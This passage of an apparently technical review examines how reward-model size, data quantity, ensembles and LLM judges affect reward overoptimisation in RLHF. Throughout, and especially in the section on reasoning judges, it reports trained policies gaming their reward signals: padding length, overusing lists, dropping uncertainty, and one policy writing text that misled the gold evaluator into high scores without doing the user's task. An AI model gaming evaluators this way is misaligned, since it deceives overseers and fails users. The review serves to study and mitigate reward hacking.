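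The relation between the number of comparisons and the peak gold score was the same at all three proxy sizes, but the researchers did not fit a law for size itself or train a policy.

Their theory puts a ceiling on the gold score that depends on the KL distance and the number of comparisons, but not on the reward model's size. Size can still matter in practice, because the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers that don't appear in them. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and better generalisation is one of the main benefits one would expect from a larger model.

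### Trained policies since 2025

Several teams have recently trained policies against reward models of different sizes, usually as a side experiment within a larger project. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7B policy against reward models from 7B to 72B. The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after a correction for style. Its accuracy on the AIME25 maths competition was also about 3% higher than that of the policy trained with the 7B reward model.

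In the training curves, the policy trained against the 7B reward model raised its score partly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. This fits the explanation that smaller reward models rely more on crude signs of quality, which stop working on answers unlike those in their training data. Longer answers are sometimes better, however, so a gold curve for each reward model size would make the evidence stronger.

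*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) provides a cleaner series of sizes. The policy is a 7B model that answers questions about images and learns when to call a tool. Four Qwen2.5 models from the same Instruct series served as reward models. The scores below are for three sets of benchmark questions about high-resolution images:

| Reward model | HR-Bench, 4K images | HR-Bench, 8K images | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
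| None (initial policy) | 69.6 | 63.0 | 69.1 |
| 7B | 73.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 |
| 14B | 75.1 | 72.1 | 85.9 |
| 32B | 76.0 | 73.3 | 88.0 |
| 72B | 76.9 | 74.0 | 90.1 |

Each increase in the reward model's size improved scores on all three benchmarks. Going from 7B to 14B added 2.0 to 5.8 points, and the much larger step from 14B to 72B added 1.8 to 4.2. This flattening is plausible, since the scores on V* are nearing 100. It can't confirm or refute the 2022 law, because the table gives only one final score for each size and doesn't show whether any of the policies had passed its peak. The main experiments used the 72B reward model, so any tuning done with it could have favoured it in this comparison.

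Larger reward models also led to better image generators in *RewardDance* (2025). A full-size generator gained more from a larger reward model than a smaller version of the same generator did. Because policy size and reward-model size can interact in this way, a sweep with one small policy may underestimate how much a large reward model would help a large policy.

*RewardDance* also claims that larger reward models resist reward hacking better, on the evidence that their scores stayed more spread out during training. A wide spread is encouraging because a policy that had settled on a single trick would produce similar outputs with similar scores. But each reward model scores on its own scale, and a larger model might simply give more extreme scores. An outside evaluator would have to confirm that the outputs stayed good.

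These three studies all support using a larger reward model, but none fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ across sizes. Recent training runs therefore support the general direction of the 2022 result better than they support its formulas.

### Where larger models do worse

The trend often doesn't hold among publicly released reward models. *RM-R1* (2025) points out that in two families of scalar reward models, the smaller version outscored the larger one on benchmarks: 7B against 20B for InternLM2, and 8B against 27B for Skywork. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models from 0.6B to 20B on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit typical weaknesses of reward models. On average, each model scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. The 20B InternLM2 model did worse in most categories than the 3B and 8B Skywork models.

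Two reward models did worse than chance when the altered answer in a pair had its expressions of uncertainty removed to make it sound more confident. A 3B model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of those pairs, and an 8B model from another family did so in 40%. A policy trained against either model could raise its reward by removing expressions of uncertainty from its answers.

Neither study refutes the parameter sweep, because neither trained policies in these comparisons and the reward models differed in much more than size. Even Skywork's 8B and 27B reward models have different bases, Llama for the 8B and Gemma for the 27B. When *RM-R1* applied one training recipe to Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B, the larger models scored better and also gained more from the training. However, those models write out their reasoning before they judge, so the result may not carry over to scalar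 reward models.

The gains from size can also level off within a controlled series. *SoliReward* (2025) trained reward models for generated video at 1B, 8B and 14B. Moving from 1B to 8B raised accuracy on unfamiliar videos by up to 5 points, but moving to 14B added little. The paper suggests that the 14B model needed more data, or more varied data, than was available. The gap between the scores of good and bad videos also widened with size, from 2.95 to 5.51 in one category, but this may partly reflect a change in the scale of the scores.

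Parameter count is a useful guide for choosing among reward models with the same base, data and training recipe, but a poor one for comparing unrelated models. Testing two or three candidates against the same policy is safer than taking the largest. The test should run until at least one gold curve has clearly turned down. If all the curves are still rising, the differences may be as small as those in the first rows of the illustrative table, and the test can't show which reward model will hold up under longer training.

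The amount of compute a larger reward model adds depends on its size relative to the policy. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to learn from it. A policy that writes a token and then trains on it once therefore uses about eight operations per parameter, while a reward model that scores the token uses about two. A reward model the same size as the policy adds about a quarter to the arithmetic. With a 7B policy, moving from a 7B to a 72B reward model nearly triples the total. The same compute would allow almost three times as many training steps with the smaller reward model, but choosing it for the extra steps is worthwhile only if the policy is still well short of its peak.

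## More preference data or several reward models instead of a larger one

If a team has no larger base model to build on, or lacks the compute to score every answer with one, it can instead collect more comparisons, or train several reward models of the size it has and combine their scores.

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data for a 12M reward model and found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with data than with reward-model size. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of size and data.

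The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons was roughly the same for every model size, so larger models did not need noticeably fewer examples to reach it. Above it, the larger models improved faster than the smaller ones. Gao and colleagues caution that some of their unpublished results contradicted the shared threshold.

Gao and colleagues tested whether small datasets failed only because they gave the model fewer weight updates. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

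Extra passes can make the reward model worse. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain why in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, using an example of three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the third answer wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third answer's score rises above the first's, so every further pass widens the gap. A policy trained to maximise this score learns to choose the third answer and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

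A single pass does less damage because one comparison moves the scores only slightly. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the hard labels with the model's own predicted probabilities during training, which keeps rarely compared answers from getting extreme scores.

### Can data replace size?

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss (the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons kept out of training) would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. If this is right, a small model with enough data is as good as a larger one with less, and a team can check this before training any policy. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at best-of-1,000 and found what they call "weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

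Among reward models of the same size, lower validation loss does not guarantee less overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five 44M-parameter reward models on the same clean labels with different random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did.

The two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues compared models trained on very different amounts of data, and most of their points are averages over several seeds, whereas Coste and colleagues compared single models with nearly the same loss. Validation loss can probably show that training on 50,000 comparisons is better than training on 5,000, but it is a poor way to choose between two models that differ only in their random seed.

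More data may also narrow the gap between larger and smaller reward models. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), larger reward models generally predicted preferences better, but performance converged across all sizes as the dataset grew. Gao and colleagues saw larger models improve faster, which would widen the gap at first. The personalisation study measured only preference prediction, so it doesn't show whether smaller models would work as well as larger ones when a policy is optimised against them.

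### How slowly the gains grow

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random subset of these answers relevant. The expected gain $\Delta$ in gold reward over the initial policy then satisfies

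$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL distance the policy may move, in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. This probability expresses how much comparisons for one prompt apply to another.

The bound combines two separate arguments. One concerns the KL distance. The initial policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the reward of its answer is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A general inequality between expectations under two distributions gives, for any $t > 0$,

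$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives the tightest bound, yields $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't raise the probability of good answers enough to gain more than this.

The number of comparisons also limits how much the policy can gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even if the rewards of the relevant answers were known exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the best of them. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. After allowing for prompts with no relevant answers in the data, the average gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

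This limit applies however the reward model is trained, and noisy labels do not raise it. Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large $K$ and $M$, a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair once, and choose the highest-ranked relevant answer.

The logarithm makes additional data much less valuable than one might hope. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, the ceilings are:

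| Comparisons | Ceiling if every answer is relevant ($p = 1$) | Ceiling if one in 1,000 is ($p = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.2σ | 2.0σ |
| 30,000 | 4.7σ | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 3.6σ |

A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about 25% when $p = 1$ and by about 80% when $p = 0.001$, so collecting more data is more worthwhile when comparisons carry over poorly between prompts.

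More data also supports only a little more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$, so a hundredfold increase in $M$ adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, to $K$. This isn't a stopping rule for PPO, because PPO uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation.

### Testing the law

To test the predicted dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured each proxy's peak gold gain and fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results from ten dataset sizes.

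For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, the square-root-log curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The square-root-log curve accounted for 98.9% for the 1.7B proxy and 97.2% for the 4B proxy. With noisy labels, which were tested on the two smaller proxies, the figures fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

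The square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. A curve in plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0% of the variation at 0.6B and fit slightly better than the square-root version when the labels were noisy. The square-root version fit significantly better only for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

From 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.83 to 3.55, or about 25%. The gold gain needn't rise by the same percentage, because the fitted curve has its own intercept $a$. On that curve, another improvement of the same size would take about 85 million comparisons. It would take 30 million if the gain followed plain $\log M$, and few teams could collect either number from people.

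Three features of the experiment limit how far the result carries over:

- The dataset grew by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the number of comparisons from the variety of prompts.
- Training made one pass in batches of 600, which gave the smallest dataset a single weight update and the largest 500. Part of the early rise could come from longer training. The four-pass control by Gao and colleagues makes this less likely, but they used different models.
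- Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the initial policy had written. A policy trained with PPO can move to answers that the initial policy would almost never write, and they leave that test to future work.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble of reward models is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining $k$ scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

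$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, so an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it. Here is an invented example with five reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | True quality | The five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
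|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Fools one model | 0.5 | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fools all five | 0.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the correct one because one model overrates the second answer so much. The two conservative rules avoid this error. All three rules rank the third answer highest because the models agree on it.

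The worst-case rule requires scores on a common scale, but the Bradley–Terry loss lets each model add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt. If one model's constant is five points lower than the others', that model will nearly always give the lowest score, and the ensemble will act almost like a single reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

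### Early results

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under best-of-n, ensembles of 44M-parameter models improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped, the improvement was up to about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). The two conservative rules for combining the models' scores showed no overoptimisation with or without the flipped labels, but taking the mean led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped.

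These percentages exaggerate the difference. The gold evaluator preferred the ensemble's answer to a single model's on about 58% of prompts with noisy labels, and on 72% to 74% with 1.3B reward models. Ensembles therefore still helped when the reward model was nearly as large as the 1.4B policy, and they helped at every dataset size that Coste and colleagues tried.

With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

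Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model with ensembles whose members had different ones.

On a summarisation task with the 3B models, best-of-n answers beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same answers, so combining them removes less of the error. On a third task, which rewarded only factual consistency, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well and neither helped much.

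Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. A policy trained as a helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these patterns.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble reflects uncertainty near the boundary between better and worse answers, but understates it far from the training data. All the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction there, so their disagreement would be lowest where a warning is most useful.

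The difference between the two studies may come partly from their labels. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any style of answer, but human labellers can have consistent tastes, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every reward model trained on their choices can learn these tastes, and a policy can then exaggerate them.

### Newer versions of the same idea

Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). One alternative it lists is training a single model to predict both a mean and a variance. Much of the other recent work tries to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one language model and differ only in their scoring layers, and others that train a small set of additional weights for each member. An earlier comparison it cites found the second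 kind more effective against reward hacking. The members of both kinds still start from the same pretrained model, the weakness Eisenstein and colleagues identified.

The conservative rules have also gained a common theoretical basis. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards and derives one effective reward from it. One of its two routes is to assume that the true distribution may be somewhat worse than the estimated one. For an ensemble, the standard formula for this kind of caution is

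$$r_{\text{eff}} = -\tau \log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big).$$

This is the mean when $\tau$ is very large and becomes the worst case as $\tau$ approaches zero. In between, it is close to the uncertainty-weighted rule, the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. A team can therefore choose among these rules by setting $\tau$ according to how cautious it wants to be.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule without separate reward models. It trains several policies directly on preferences, converts each policy's probabilities into an implied reward, and uses the lowest. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also uses uncertainty in policy training, and can obtain it by prompting a language model instead of training an ensemble.

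*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* puts a number on the shared errors that averaging leaves in place. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$. Averaging $k$ models leaves an error variance of

$$v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}.$$

If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the best-of-n answer's quality is overstated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. If the shared and independent parts of each model's error both have a variance of 0.5, the bound for 1,000 candidate answers is 3.7 with one reward model and 2.9 with the average of five. Averaging more models cannot reduce the bound below 2.6.

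In an audit of real reward models, four models carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Another test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each maths problem, written by a small policy that rarely solved them. Choosing by the plain average of the five models' scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, although 36.7% had at least one correct answer to choose from. Using all five raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate rules for combining their scores clearly beat the plain average.

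That seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, whose conservative rules beat the mean when labels were noisy. But they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With only 32, the search is less likely to find an answer that one model scores far too highly, so a conservative rule has fewer such errors to prevent.

### Choosing between them

Which option is worth paying for depends on where the reward model's errors come from, and a team can test for this before committing to either:

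| Source of the errors | Test | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Validation loss is clearly lower with all the data than with half | More comparisons | Biases in the labels |
| Chance differences between training runs | Reward models with other seeds give the optimised answers much lower scores | An ensemble with different seeds | Errors from shared pretraining |
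| Shared pretraining | Reward models with another base give those answers lower scores | Ensemble members with different bases | Errors learned from the same comparisons |
| The comparisons themselves | All members score the answers highly, but people or an answer key do not | New comparisons aimed at the error | Errors nobody has noticed yet |

Pretraining five models from scratch won't help a team that can't afford one larger reward model. The practical substitute is to build each ensemble member on a different published model, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this. The audit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* can't settle whether it works either, because both of its two-model ensembles came from a single model family.

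More comparisons of the same kind may not correct an error that the reward models share. In the assistant data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels did little to train the reward models to penalise lists. Comparisons in which a list loses to a better answer would help more. Those pairs have to come from policies that have already started to overuse lists, which is a reason to retrain the reward models during the run.

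An ensemble counts as one reward model, so holding it fixed across runs means fixing its members, the rule for combining them and the value of $\lambda$. A comparison with a larger single model should also use the same compute for both. Scoring an answer with five separate 3B models takes about as much arithmetic as scoring it with one 15B model.

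## Reward-model size in large training runs and with LLM judges

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of size with small scalar reward models that learned from a larger one. In large training runs, developers use reward models with billions of parameters, train them on human preferences or known answers, and test the resulting policies on public benchmarks. Many now use LLM judges. A larger reward model usually helps in these settings too, but several experiments found the opposite.

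### Scalar reward models on public benchmarks

In December 2024, *Does RLHF Scale?* compared 9B and 32B reward models for training a 9B policy. The researchers trained both reward models on the same data, with minor changes to the training settings. The reward models learned from preference pairs on chat prompts, and learned to predict whether an answer was correct on maths and code. The policy wrote 4 or 16 answers to each prompt during training, and the researchers tried both PPO and GRPO.

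The table shows each policy's average score on four reasoning benchmarks: MATH and GSM8K for maths, GPQA for science and LiveCodeBench for programming. The initial policy averaged 45.6.

| Algorithm | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | 4 | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| PPO | 16 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 48.3 | 49.5 |

The larger reward model did better in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The researchers give no error bars, and all four comparisons use the same two reward models, so a lucky training run for the 32B model would affect all four results.

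Writing more answers per prompt made up part of the difference, but it took more computation than using the larger reward model. By the rule of thumb given earlier, four answers scored by the 32B model take about 38% of the arithmetic of sixteen answers scored by the 9B model, and they produced a better policy with both algorithms.

The larger reward model was not better on every benchmark. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 32B reward model did worse than the 9B one with PPO, and the results with GRPO were mixed. On AlignBench, which tests how well answers match people's preferences, the smaller reward model was clearly better. The researchers suggest that the larger model overfitted noise in the preference data. This would explain why it did worse on chat but not on maths, where the labels for correct answers are more reliable.

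They did not test this explanation, and random noise alone probably isn't enough to explain their finding. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the preference labels at random, larger reward models still produced better results. But human labels also contain consistent biases, which a larger model might learn more thoroughly.

Increasing the reward model's size affected best-of-n results more than it affected trained policies. A team that measures the benefit of size only with best-of-n could therefore overestimate how much a larger reward model will help in a full training run.

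### A wider range of sizes

*Nemotron-Cascade*, published a year later, covers a wider range of reward-model sizes. The researchers trained scalar reward models based on Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, each on 82,000 preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of fixed answer pairs, rose with every increase in size, from 92.0% at 7B to 95.2% at 72B.

The same 7B policy was then trained against each reward model. The 72B reward model led to the highest ArenaHard score after a correction for style. The 7B reward model encouraged longer answers, and its policy lost much of its ArenaHard score after the correction. One would expect the opposite if larger reward models simply learned human biases more thoroughly.

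The preference data may explain why reward-model size helped on chat here but not on AlignBench. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team dropped from one of its human datasets the pairs that annotators had rated about equal. It also added pairs in which the stronger of two language models gave the worse answer because it had received a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. A reward model can't learn to rank these pairs correctly by preferring the more polished answer. But the two studies also differ in models, benchmarks and training methods, so the data may not be the reason.

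The 72B model's advantage of about 3% over the 7B model on the AIME25 maths competition amounts to about one problem out of 30. On code benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

The maths gain may have arisen because the smaller reward model did more damage to skills that the policy already had. It is unlikely to mean that the 72B model was better at recognising correct solutions. The recipe for this stage excludes prompts on maths and competitive programming, because maths prompts lowered the AIME25 score by 2% in an early experiment. If the size comparison followed the same recipe, the 72B model never scored a maths solution.

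Some of the 72B model's advantage may come from the training settings. With the 7B reward model, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 350. Averaging the loss over whole answers instead of individual tokens moved it to step 550, and limiting extreme rewards as well moved it to step 950:

| Settings with the 7B reward model | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style |
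|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged over answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Loss averaged over answers, extreme rewards limited | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last 400 steps raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the corrected score by 0.8, so the extra training seems to have improved style more than substance.

With the 72B reward model, training stayed stable without these measures. That test used a different policy, an 8B model, so it doesn't show that the reward model alone made the difference. The comparison across sizes used the simple recipe that works for the 72B model. Using the same settings for every size makes the comparison easy to interpret, but it may understate how well the 7B model could do with settings tuned for it. A fairer test would tune each size separately with the same budget.

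### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues extended the question to LLM judges in October 2026. In one series of their main sweep, they trained a 4B policy with judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. In the other, they used a 4B judge to train policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Both series include the pairing of a 4B judge with a 4B policy, so there were eight distinct pairings. The researchers ran each pairing with a judge that gives only a verdict and with one that reasons first, making sixteen runs in total.

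At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and online DPO increased the probability of the one the judge preferred. Most runs lasted about 460 steps.

With verdict-only judges, the 4B policy's average gold Elo over its five best snapshots was 1467 with the 4B judge, 1513 with the 8B judge and 1630 with the 14B judge. The gains continued well after the judge became larger than the policy. A formula fitted to the whole sweep gives 136 Elo points per doubling of judge size, but the actual gain from 4B to 14B was only about 90 points per doubling, which suggests that size mattered more among the smaller judges.

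Results with reasoning judges were less regular. The policy's score rose from about 1326 with the 4B judge to 1488 with the 8B judge, then fell to 1437 with the 14B judge. Each setting had only one run, so the fall could be due to chance.

A team with a fixed number of parameters might want to know whether to put them into the policy or the judge. Raychev and colleagues' runs include two ways of dividing 12B:

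| Division of 12B parameters | Verdict-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B policy, 4B judge | 1645 | 1402 |
| 4B policy, 8B judge | 1513 | 1488 |

The larger policy was the better choice when the judge gave only a verdict, and the larger judge was better when the judge also wrote out its reasoning. The totals don't represent equal compute, because a reasoning judge writes much more text. They also leave out the compute needed to run the finished model. A developer needs the judge only during training, but an 8B policy takes about twice as much arithmetic per token as a 4B policy whenever people use it.

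A judge that knows more than the policy can pass on some of that knowledge through its scores, so gains from a larger judge don't show what would happen if no larger judge existed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a 27B judge to train a 1.7B policy, and acknowledges that it could not rule out that much of the benefit came from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. The experiment used one seed and only maths problems, and the paper calls for tests with larger policies.

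The benefit of a larger judge can also level off. *RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to find information in a graph, with Mistral models of 8B, 24B and 128B as judges. With the 8B judge, the agent did worse than an existing baseline method. The 24B judge led to much better results, but the 128B judge added only a marginal gain. The smallest judge gave the highest rewards and the largest gave the lowest, so ranking the judges by training reward alone would have put them in the wrong order. The three judges come from different Mistral product lines, so they probably differ in more than size.

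### Verdict-only judges against reasoning judges

Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than verdict-only judges of the same size did. In policy training, the verdict-only judges nevertheless did better in seven of the eight pairings. The table gives their advantage in gold Elo, averaged over each run's five best snapshots:

| Policy | Judge | Verdict-only advantage | 95% interval |
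|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 |

Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. But the intervals account only for the limited number of story comparisons, not for how much a result would change if the researchers retrained the judge or the policy. Four of the eight results also involve 4B judges, so one unusually good or bad 4B judge could affect all four.

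The advantage grew steadily with policy size, from −19 points for the 0.6B policy to 243 for the 8B one. Larger policies also peaked earlier under the reasoning judge. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of their runs, the 4B policy at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. The earlier peaks are consistent with more capable policies finding a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not identify those weaknesses. Under verdict-only judges, by contrast, larger policies reached higher gold scores at every size the researchers tried.

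Raychev and colleagues changed the training method along with the format, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. They trained the verdict-only judges with supervised fine-tuning, which directly teaches the correct verdict, and the reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewards any chain of reasoning that ends in the correct verdict, even a poor one.

Their runs with off-the-shelf judges help here, since neither judge had received the extra training. All the judges and policies in these runs had 4B parameters:

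| Peak gold Elo of the policy | Verdict-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf judge | 476 | 542 |
| Trained judge | 961 | 803 |

Without extra training, the reasoning judge led by 66 points. Training improved both judges but helped the verdict-only judge far more, and it then led by 158 points. The reversal therefore seems to depend on how the judges learned, though each result again comes from a single run.

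More training did not always make a reasoning judge more useful either. An earlier checkpoint of a 4B judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3% accuracy. The policies in this test trained on 40,000 prompts instead of the usual 90,000, so the result might not hold in a longer run.

A higher gold rating did not always come with more varied writing. Stories from the verdict-only run in which 94% shared an opening line also repeated lines more often than stories from the matching policy trained with a reasoning judge.

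### Why another study found the opposite

Seven months earlier, Liu and colleagues had found that policies trained with reasoning judges got much higher scores from the gold evaluator, a 120B OpenAI model. They used Qwen3 judges to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on general instructions. The judges rated each answer from 0 to 9.

The verdict-only judges had between 1.7B and 14B parameters. With larger judges, the policy's gold score generally peaked higher and declined later, much as in Gao and colleagues' sweep, but it declined with every judge. By the end of training, most policies received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold evaluator rated their answers poorly.

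This result may be consistent with the milder declines under Raychev and colleagues' verdict-only judges. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps and Raychev and colleagues for about 460, so Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing runs may have stopped before a large decline. However, the two studies used different algorithms, so their steps aren't equivalent.

With reasoning judges of 4B and 8B, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. When Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it had learned to write text that misled the gold evaluator into giving high scores without doing what the user had asked. They saw this consistently in more than 100 answers. Changing the gold evaluator's instructions to guard against this behaviour did not stop it from giving such answers high scores.

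The same policy also did well on ArenaHard, where GPT-4.1 preferred it to the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The benchmark uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs, but these differences were not enough to expose the problem. Because GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as the gold evaluator, this result doesn't show whether an evaluator from another family would also have overrated the policy.

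The gold scores from these runs are therefore poor evidence that reasoning judges produce better policies. They do show that a judge's parameter count can matter less than its training. The 14B verdict-only judge agreed slightly more with the gold evaluator than the 4B reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge reached a much higher gold score.

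Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO. Skipping the imitation stage lowered the 4B judge's agreement only from 85.9 to 85.1. But policies trained with the GRPO-only judges showed the same collapse in gold score as policies trained with verdict-only judges.

This helps reconcile the two studies, because Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone. They had tried training a 4B judge to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary 32B Qwen3 model, but its agreement with the gold labels reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. They could not use the gold evaluator's reasoning, because that evaluator gave only verdicts.

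The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to reason at three lengths:

| Average length of reasoning | Agreement with the gold evaluator |
|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the judge that reasoned least showed the most severe reward hacking, while those trained with the judge that reasoned longest had the highest gold scores on average. Judges with the same parameter count can therefore differ greatly in the compute they need and the policies they produce.

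The studies also differ in whether the gold evaluator reasons, and nobody has tested the effect of this difference. Verdict-only judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold evaluator also gives verdicts without reasoning, while reasoning judges did best in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold evaluator reasons at length. Judges may share more errors with an evaluator that uses the same format, which would give them an unfair advantage in both studies.

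Researchers could test this without training new policies by having a verdict-only and a reasoning gold evaluator, both trained on the same labels, rescore the saved answers from all the runs. If each evaluator favoured judges of its own format, the original results would be weak evidence about which format is better. People would also need to rate a sample of the answers, since both evaluators might score bad answers highly.

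### When a smaller judge trained the best policy

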